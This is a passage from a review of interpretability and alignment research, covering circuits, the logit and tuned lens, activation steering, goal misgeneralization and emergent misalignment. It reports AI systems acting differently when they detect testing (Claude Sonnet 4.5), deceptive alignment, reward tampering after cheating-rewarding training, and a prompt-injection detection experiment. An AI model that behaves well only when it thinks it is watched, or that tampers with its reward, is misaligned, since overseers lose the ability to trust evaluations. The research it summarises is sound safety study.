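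Doubts about scale were harder to answer. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve neurons but spent months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, studying all of InceptionV1 would take more than 80 years of work. They replied that people can usually grasp the basics of a group of neurons at a glance, but this resolves the problem only if a basic understanding is enough. By mid-2020 the project's chat channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active.

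Elhage and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with transformers. They had made little progress on MLP layers, and because many attention heads interact with those layers, they thought their methods could explain less than a third of a normal model's weights. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, including induction heads, and a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper after peer review. The study covered a single narrow task in a small but real language model.

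### Do different networks learn the same circuits?

Universality had the weakest support of the three claims in 2020. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks and called this evidence anecdotal. In a later interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah made the bolder claim that different networks learn the same circuits as well as the same features.

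Induction heads support only part of this claim. They appear in nearly every transformer with at least two layers, but they don't always use the same circuit. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also produces the same behaviour by a second method. In this method, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along.

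Other evidence on whether different models learn the same circuits is also mixed. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on a mathematical task and found that they all used one family of methods, though the specific method varied between training runs. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had close matches in the other copies. Features need not correspond to single neurons, so this may understate what the models share. If circuits vary a lot, researchers have to repeat much of their work for every new model.

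### How much do induction heads explain?

Later studies mostly looked at learning a task from a few examples, the kind of in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had set aside. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads with the most influence on such tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For instance, given pairs of words and their opposites, these heads produce a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples. Some of these heads also behaved as induction heads on random repeated tokens, but several didn't.

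*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. By removing heads, the researchers found that learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. They also found that many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

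The 2025 result is strong evidence against the common summary that induction heads explain in-context learning. It doesn't directly refute the 2022 hypothesis, which was about loss at different positions in a text. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training. The 2025 result fits that warning, since heads that begin as induction heads can cause the jump and later do something else.

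### Circuit tracing

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published *circuit tracing*, a method that automates much of what the Distill group had done by hand, and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they kept the attention patterns fixed and computed how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then simplified the resulting graph of the steps from prompt to answer.

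When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Olah and colleagues had proposed the same test in 2020, writing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing it.

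The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The substitute model also computes some things differently from the real one. And because the method keeps attention fixed, it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token, which is the main step in an induction head. Anthropic published an extension in July 2025 that partly addresses this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

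In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that the circuits for simple tasks are small enough to read. Olah and colleagues had already suggested training networks to avoid neurons with mixed meanings. The circuits are easier to read, but these models need far more computing than ordinary ones of similar ability. In January 2026, *MIT Technology Review* included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies.

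### The payoff for safety

Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons why induction heads might matter for safety. If abilities can appear suddenly in training, dangerous ones might too. In-context learning also means that a model's behaviour can change after training, and some researchers feared that it might hide an internal process pursuing goals of its own. Olsson and colleagues reported no sign of such a process, but most of their evidence came from models too small to be a safety concern.

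Critics have questioned how useful the explanations are. In 2023 Stephen Casper argued that interpretability research had produced few tools that engineers could use on real problems. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had produced little, and that large networks, like other complex systems, may not reduce to mechanisms that people can understand. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure progress. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, was a main contributor to both of Anthropic's transformer papers, so his change of direction is harder to dismiss than an outsider's criticism.

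The best counterexample comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal representations that became active when the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on detecting the test. Ordinary testing could hardly have shown this. The researchers found it without working out a full circuit, so it supports the 2020 claim about features more than the one about circuits.

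## The logit lens and other blog posts that became standard tools

In August 2020, five months after Distill opened its Circuits series, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The blogger took activations from the middle of GPT-2 and converted them into a next-token prediction, as if the model had stopped there, and called this the *logit lens*, after *logits*, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. The method gave a much quicker look inside a language model than explaining a single circuit, which can take researchers months. The post included a notebook of code so readers could try the method on their own text.

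### A guess at every layer

A transformer ends with two steps. It normalises the residual stream, which rescales the numbers to a standard size, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same two steps to h_ℓ, the stream after layer ℓ:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

Each layer of the model adds something to the residual stream, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method needs no training.

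Suppose a toy model with 12 layers knows only the tokens "Paris", "Rome" and "a". Each has its own direction in the stream, at right angles to the others. Normalising divides the stream by its length, and the output matrix multiplies by 4. After "The capital of France is", the stream might develop like this:

| After layer | Amount of "Paris", "Rome", "a" | Length | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
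| 4 | 2, 3, 6 | 7 | 1.1, 1.7, 3.4 | 8%, 14%, 78% |
| 8 | 4, 7, 4 | 9 | 1.8, 3.1, 1.8 | 17%, 65%, 17% |
| 12 | 9, 6, 2 | 11 | 3.3, 2.2, 0.7 | 71%, 24%, 6% |

The top guess starts as a common word that fits the grammar, becomes the wrong capital, and ends as the right one.

The post's main example was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final choice was usually near the top of the list. After "an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" in some layers and "oregressive" in later ones. After "175", the top guess was at first "million" and finally a comma, although the correct word was "billion".

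nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the method works at all. A layer that only adds to the stream can easily leave it mostly as it is. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. Both reasons suggest that tokens should keep roughly the same directions from layer to layer.

After a single layer of GPT-2, the logit lens reading was already closer to the final prediction than to the input token, although the early layers might be expected to resemble the input and change gradually towards the output. This was puzzling because a model sometimes has to copy an earlier word. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first in the lens reading only in the last few layers.

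Induction heads, which Anthropic described in 2021, plausibly explain how a model can copy a token that the logit lens doesn't show. The token's identity can remain in the residual stream in a form that the output matrix doesn't pick up, and a head can still copy it. The logit lens post warned that the activations probably held other information that the lens couldn't show.

### What forum readers made of it

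Readers' comments quickly improved the post. One reader pointed out that the KL divergence, which the post used to measure difference, depends on which distribution comes first. At readers' suggestion, nostalgebraist also compared each layer with the input and added the results to the post. The jump after the first layer was smaller but still present, and "plasma" remained unusually visible in later layers. Another reader didn't find the jump surprising, because the model can't use the preceding words until the first layer.

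Evan Hubinger called the logit lens post very neat and suggested training a linear map at each layer to recover the input. Researchers later improved the lens with a very similar map that predicts the output instead. In the same exchange, nostalgebraist guessed that GPT-2 fit far more than 1,600 directions into its stream of 1,600 numbers by making them only nearly perpendicular, and asked whether there were standard techniques for studying this. The reply recommended an existing matrix factorization method but expressed doubt that it would find all the directions. nostalgebraist's guess is close to the idea of superposition in language models, which a paper made famous two years later.

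The post's author described the observation as one they had "not seen made elsewhere", but a commenter later found that Kao, Wu and colleagues had published essentially the same technique a few months earlier in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020). They fed every layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, into its output layer and found that this could reconstruct the input sentence. They presented this as a surprising fact about BERT and used it to improve the model's performance by duplicating some of its layers. The technique would therefore have existed without the LessWrong post, but the post offered it as a way to watch a prediction form.

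LessWrong members vote each year on which posts from more than a year earlier made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), members nominated 400 posts, and the 121 that received at least one written review went on to the final vote. The logit lens post did well enough in earlier voting to appear in Vaniver's *2020 Review Article* (2022), an overview of the more popular nominees, which gave it one short sentence. But it seems to have missed the final vote because, well over a year after it appeared, nobody had written a review explaining why it mattered.

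### Where the lens fails

The logit lens works only if the middle of a network represents tokens in much the same way as the end, and training doesn't require that. In May 2021, nostalgebraist released another notebook applying the method to more models, including GPT-Neo, an open family modeled on GPT-3. The method gave little useful information about GPT-Neo, though a variant that kept the model's last layer in the calculation helped somewhat.

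Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues examined these failures systematically in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Even with the variant, the readings from a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights made no sense before layer 21. For two other open language models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read.

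One cause is that later layers may add much the same thing whatever the text. Suppose layers 5 to 12 of the toy model always lower the amount of "a" by 4. The lens at layer 4 leaves this out, so it overrates "a" every time. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text and compared the lens's averages with the final layer's. For the GPT-Neo model, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. So when a word drops down the list from one layer to the next, the only reason may be that the lens's bias has shrunk.

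Layers can also store the same information in different directions, which Belrose and colleagues call *representational drift*. They compared how the numbers in the stream vary together at each layer of the largest Pythia model. These patterns were less alike the further apart two layers were, and the last layer's pattern often differed sharply from those before it.

### The tuned lens

The *tuned lens* corrects both problems with a small translation step for each layer:

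TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's directions into those the output matrix uses, and b_ℓ adds a constant to make up for what the later layers usually contribute. In the toy model at layer 4, a constant of −4 for "a" changes the amounts to 2, 3 and 2. The probability of "a" falls from 78% to 22%, and "Rome" becomes the top guess.

Belrose and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and chose A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average of

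KL(final prediction ‖ TunedLens(h_ℓ))

Each lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the actual next token, because training on the latter could teach the lens facts about language that the model hadn't learned. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on all the model families tested, which included models with up to 20 billion weights. It also did better in most of the practical tests. In one, Belrose and colleagues added a line to multiple-choice prompts that told Pythia 12B to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. They then tested whether a program trained only on normal prompts could detect the altered ones from how the predictions changed across layers, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

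| Question set | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Rival method using one middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens usually detected attacks better than the logit lens, but the alternative method, which doesn't translate anything into tokens, did at least as well on five of these six sets. Someone who only wanted to catch such attacks would have had little reason to use a lens.

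A trained lens could also pick up information in the stream that the model never uses. To check this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model. At layer 18 of a small Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. The original post had no such test.

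The plain logit lens is still better than the tuned lens for some purposes. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues used it to study how Llama 2 translates between languages other than English. When the model translated a French word into Chinese, for example, the middle layers often gave the English word first. The researchers avoided the tuned lens because its training pushes every layer's reading towards the final answer, which could have hidden the English step.

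### From a post to a textbook

Belrose and colleagues list several research groups that had used the logit lens by early 2023. Danny Halawi and colleagues, for instance, gave models worked examples with wrong answers and found that predictions read from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones. Others applied the output matrix directly to a model's weights to see which words a given part of the network makes more likely.

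Teaching material and software spread the method further. The logit lens appears in a demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, and in the exercises of ARENA, a training course for people entering alignment research. In the online draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook on language technology, Dan Jurafsky and James Martin describe the logit lens as a useful trick that doesn't always work perfectly.

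More than 70 later forum posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, including ten from the first seven months of 2026. A link isn't always an endorsement, and the highest-rated of these posts argues against most of the ways interpretability is supposed to reduce risk from AI. The logit lens is still in use. In October 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep a secret and compared ways of extracting it. The logit lens helped, although starting the model's answer for it often worked better.

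The logit lens's main limit is that it can describe a layer only as a list of likely next tokens. Newer methods try to get past this. Patchscopes, from 2024, inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has a model describe it in words. In December 2025, researchers released *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their answers can express things that no single token can, such as what a model has inferred about its user, but they can also be fluent and wrong. The logit lens can mislead too, but anyone can repeat the two fixed steps that produce its output.

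### Attribution patching and activation steering

*Attribution patching* also spread from a blog post. It speeds up *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two similar prompts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see how much the answer changes. This shows whether that activation matters, but testing every activation this way is slow, because each needs its own run and a large model has millions of them.

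In February 2023 Nanda described a shortcut on his website, from an unfinished project at Anthropic. It estimates the effect of copying activation *a* as

effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) × (slope of the answer's score with respect to *a*)

where a₁ and a₂ are its values in the two runs. If they are 2.0 and 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes at once, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass cover every activation. The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line, and Nanda warned that it did poorly for large changes, such as replacing a whole residual stream.

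Eight months later, Aaquib Syed and colleagues ran the first formal test and found that the shortcut recovered known circuits better than a slower automated method. In 2024 a Google DeepMind group that included Nanda showed that the shortcut could miss important components, for example when an attention head was already giving nearly all its attention to one token, and proposed corrections. Researchers have since used it to find circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, where testing each feature separately would take far too long. Researchers had used similar mathematics since at least 2016 to estimate which parts of a network they could delete.

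*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues posted a simple version on LessWrong. They ran GPT-2 on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model was writing:

h′ = h + c(h_Love − h_Hate)

With c set to 5, the model continued "I hate you because" much more affectionately. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already steered GPT-2 with added vectors in 2022, but they searched for each vector, whereas the post's method needed only a pair of words.

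Turner's group followed the post with a paper three months later. In December 2023 Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs of examples and used the average to make Llama 2 more or less sycophantic. But in 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that steering worked very unevenly, and that on some inputs it had the opposite of the intended effect. On AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, instructions in the prompt controlled the model's behaviour better than any steering method tested.

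Steering has turned out to be more useful for experiments than for controlling products. For example, a prompt can't reliably make a model stop noticing that it is in a test, so researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had to change its activations instead.

### Speed, checking and credit

Blogging helped all these methods get started quickly. nostalgebraist could publish an observation before solving the puzzles it raised, get useful corrections from strangers and update the same page. Nanda used a post to share an unfinished project with people who could finish it. A reviewer who wanted a new algorithm might reasonably have rejected either post.

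Checking the method took longer. Its failure on GPT-Neo was made public within nine months, but in a notebook that readers of the post could easily miss, and the thorough study came more than two and a half years after the post. In the meantime, anyone who used the lens on a new model had to judge whether a strange reading came from the model or the method. A commenter also later reported that changes to a software library had affected the original notebook. Peer review might not have caught the GPT-Neo failure sooner, since the lens did work on the model in the post.

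Credit is also uneven. Academic papers cite the post by pseudonym and web address, and one commenter guessed that no LessWrong post had more academic citations, though nobody in the thread had figures and many citation indexes leave out blog posts. Still, nostalgebraist has received more credit than Kao and colleagues, whose formal paper came first and whose result most users of the lens have probably never heard of. A reviewer might have asked for a citation to that paper in 2020, but on the forum it depended on a reader who happened to find the paper later.

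## Goal misgeneralization, from a theoretical worry to a tested failure

In *goal misgeneralization*, a system that meets a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one, whereas in other failures it may stop working. For years, researchers argued that this could happen but had no clear example.

### The argument of 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished what training selects a system for from what the system aims at, if it aims at anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A neural network could search, for example by comparing plans and choosing the one that scores best by some internal standard. The paper called such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal standard the *mesa-objective*.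 Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. *Inner alignment* means getting these two objectives to match. *Outer alignment* means getting the training objective to match what people intend, the problem that learning from human feedback addresses.

Their toy example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Two reward functions fit this training equally well:

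O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

If the doors are now blue and some other objects are red, an agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors would still find its way through the maze, but to the wrong thing. In the paper's words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The most worrying version is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system works out which behavior its training rewards and performs well only as a means to some other goal.

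Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments and wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood. A reader could accept the logic of the red-door example and still doubt that real training would ever produce a system that sought redness. It was also unclear whether trained networks contain explicit objectives at all. One forum critic pointed out that if they don't, finding the objective with interpretability tools would be very difficult.

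### The coin at the end of the level

In June 2021, jbkjr and Langosco wrote in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that nobody had yet demonstrated the failure in an experiment. They then described four demonstrations by a group that had met at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The first version of the full paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), used the term "objective robustness failure". The researchers took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Rohin Shah before presenting the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022.

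The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. The agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

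The other three demonstrations changed different things between training and test:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
| Keys and Chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

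The yellow gem is the weakest case because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Keys and Chests is stronger evidence because the agent earned reward only for opening chests, yet it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun with the coin moved in a small share of levels. Moving it in 2% of levels cut the failure rate to about a third, by one forum reader's estimate, and moving it more often helped more. A simple example shows why so few levels can matter. Suppose an agent ignores the coin, misses half of the moved coins, and otherwise plays perfectly. If 2% of coins are moved, it averages 9.9 points per level, while an agent that goes for the coin averages 10. Over millions of attempts, that difference can affect training. If no coins are moved, both average exactly 10, so more training of the same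 kind can't separate them.

The fix was easy partly because the researchers already knew which two goals they had to tell apart. Designers of a more general system would have to guess which of many possible substitute goals it might have learned.

The coin had some influence on the agent's behavior, though later summaries often overstate the result slightly by saying that the agent ignored it. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed fewer of them than an agent that couldn't see them would have.

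These experiments did not require better models than those already available. The ideas for the cheese maze and Keys and Chests came from earlier forum posts, the games came from a public benchmark, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

### What had the agent learned?

The training method in these experiments uses a *critic* as well as a policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and these estimates guide the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues examined what both had learned in CoinRun. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference.

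They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent that maximized those estimates would have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

This is a problem for anyone who takes CoinRun as proof of the 2019 theory. If the network chose its actions using a single objective, we would expect the two parts to agree. Langosco and colleagues said explicitly that they hadn't demonstrated mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Their results confirmed the theory's prediction about behaviour but left open what happens inside the network.

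Their formal definition is also about behaviour. It asks whether an agent's path τ is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal or as the output of a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d), summed over possible rules d

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was in advance. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new situation is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. In a small grid world, paths that reliably led to the goal's old position had a calculated probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had scripted these paths, so the test shows only that the definition can separate clear cases. The calculation is infeasible in a large environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out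 that the definition also lacks a threshold for "low reward".

The first readers on the forum were enthusiastic. Shah was glad that someone had finally run the experiments. Neel Nanda praised the videos and suggested making short clips from them, since a funny clip of an agent exploiting a boat-racing game had spread well. Jacob Hilton had no doubt that the CoinRun agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, though he noticed that one of the interpretability tests had mixed two versions of the game. The group had mainly hoped to convince machine learning researchers who didn't already take the problem seriously, as these readers did.

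### Examples outside reinforcement learning

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to any learning system. They defined it as a failure in which the system can still achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but acts in a way that fits a different goal that had also produced good results in training.

One of their five examples used no reinforcement learning. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with worked examples of evaluating expressions that had two unknown variables. Each worked example included questions about the variables' values before the answer. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as a sum of two ordinary numbers, Gopher still generated a question first, such as what the value of 6 was, even though it could do the sum. The prompt was consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking at least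 one question, and Gopher's behavior matched the second.

Another agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points. A third agent, which never stopped learning, was supposed to harvest trees sustainably. It learned to chop them as fast as possible until none were left, and it recovered only because the trees grew back. Constant retraining therefore doesn't reliably solve the problem. Here it came too late to prevent the damage, and it couldn't have helped at all if the trees had been gone for good.

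The InstructGPT example is less clear. The model would explain how to rob a shop, although OpenAI wanted it to be harmless as well as helpful. But labelers had been told during training to put helpfulness first, so some might have rated such an answer highly. If they would have preferred a polite refusal, the model's goal had misgeneralized. Otherwise, the reward was at fault, because the model was doing what its training rewarded.

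### Why a correct reward isn't enough

A reward function can correctly score everything an agent does in training and still not determine the agent's goal, because it scores only that behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this formally. Training is ambiguous between the intended goal U and another goal Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. If U and Ũ differ substantially outside training, the resulting agent may pursue Ũ in new situations.

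The result shows only what may happen, and what happens in practice depends on which goals a network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to favour goals that use simpler features or give more frequent reward. Collecting keys is a goal of the second kind, since an agent has to find a key before it can open a chest.

One remedy is to look for training situations that expose the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by choosing levels on which the agent has high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own:

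min over π of max over levels ℓ of [V\*(ℓ) − V_π(ℓ)]

Regret is the difference between V\*, the best achievable score on level ℓ, and V_π, the score of policy π on that level. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs to the end has no regret when the coin is there and a regret of 10 when it misses a coin elsewhere. The method therefore keeps selecting levels where the coin is elsewhere, even if they are rare. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would work less well, because some levels may offer little reward to any policy. The regret method reduced goal misgeneralization in the experiments, but it can only select levels that the level generator can produce. Adversarial training on images has a similar limit, because the defender has to specify in advance what the attacker may change.

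### An old problem under a new name?

Machine learning researchers already knew that systems can fail when their inputs change. Distributional shift was on the 2016 list of safety problems, and *shortcut learning* was a common term for cases such as a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. One reader of the 2022 examples thought they were ordinary failures of capability, in which the agent couldn't adapt to a changed environment.

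The critics are right that the broad phenomenon wasn't new. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a specific form of robustness failure, and DeepMind's 2018 agenda had already described a gap between an agent's training reward and its resulting behaviour. The case for a separate name depends on whether it matters that the agent stays competent.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a good reason to think that goal misgeneralization differs from ordinary generalization failures. An agent might plan using a model of how the world works and a separate, slightly wrong estimate of what is rewarding. A better model of the world would usually make the agent fail less, but when the error is in the reward estimate, a better model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. A remedy for ordinary generalization failures could then be useless or even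 harmful.

But competence alone doesn't show that an agent has a stable goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested for stable goals in 108 agents trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Some were trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects it had never had to choose between, 276 pairs in all. If an agent has consistent preferences, a score for each object should predict the agent's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which the 2017 team had applied to human preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded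 them.

The agents behaved consistently, which supports the claim that they kept some kind of goal. But the goal need not be sophisticated. An agent with a preference for crosses over rings, and a slight preference for red over black, would also get consistent scores. A shortcut and a simple goal can be the same thing, so the term "goal misgeneralization" is most useful where pursuing the wrong goal takes skill, as it does in CoinRun.

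### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always in position A. The rewards were always correct, but a model could earn them by either solving the problem or choosing A. They then tested the models on questions with the answers shuffled.

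A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. The researchers also had another model check how often the written reasoning reached the correct answer but the model then selected a wrong option:

| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Trained on shuffled answers | Trained with A always correct |
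|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 21.7% | 17.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| 7 billion | 4.0% | 10.1% |
| 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The mid-sized models in this range could often still do the maths but didn't use the result. The smallest model probably couldn't solve many of the problems, and the largest mostly resisted the shortcut. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a simpler check that looked only for the right number gave 19% for the 3-billion-parameter model instead of 66%. Mishra and colleagues also caution that size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

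This supports the claim that skills can survive while behaviour changes, but "choose A" is hardly a goal. It doesn't require the planning, or at least good reflexes, needed to run to the end of a CoinRun level. Still, the habit carried over to other subjects. In one test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled answers removed the habit completely from some models but only partly from others.

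### Explaining emergent misalignment

By 2026 goal misgeneralization had become a standard category. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents it as one of two ways a model can become misaligned, alongside a badly specified goal, and illustrates it with the coin example. Researchers use the term less consistently when they try to explain a particular language model's behavior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. In a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues, a few models tampered with their reward after training on easier ways to cheat. But that training had rewarded cheating, so the result doesn't fit the original idea of goal misgeneralization, which assumes a correct reward.

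The main dispute is over *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. The comparison is loose because the training examples in Betley's study were themselves bad.

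A competing explanation is that the model learned characters from its original training text, and that the narrow training brings out an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified internal features that correspond to such characters, including a "toxic persona", and found that strengthening them increased the misalignment while weakening them reduced it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and people doing harm.

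Other work looks for the cause in how easily a model learns each kind of behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes Anna Soligo and colleagues' argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. The paper itself investigates whether the spread of bad behaviour is surprising, given how similarly the original model represents the different kinds of data.

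These explanations are partly compatible. Code with hidden flaws could come from a careless programmer or a malicious one, so the training data don't determine what the model should learn, as with the coin. Persona features help explain which possibility the model learns. The evidence for them is also better, because researchers can change a feature and see the behaviour change, whereas "the goal misgeneralized" often just describes the outcome.

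Outsiders often can't tell whether a commercial model's failure is goal misgeneralization, because they would need to know what training rewarded and how the judges would have scored an answer the model never gave. Shah and colleagues were able to ask the InstructGPT team, whose best guess was that some labelers would have rated the harmful answers highly and others wouldn't.

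## Superposition, from toy model to sparse autoencoders

A complete list of what a network represents would make it easier for researchers to work out what goal it has learned. They can't compile one by examining individual neurons, because most neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the neurons in GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

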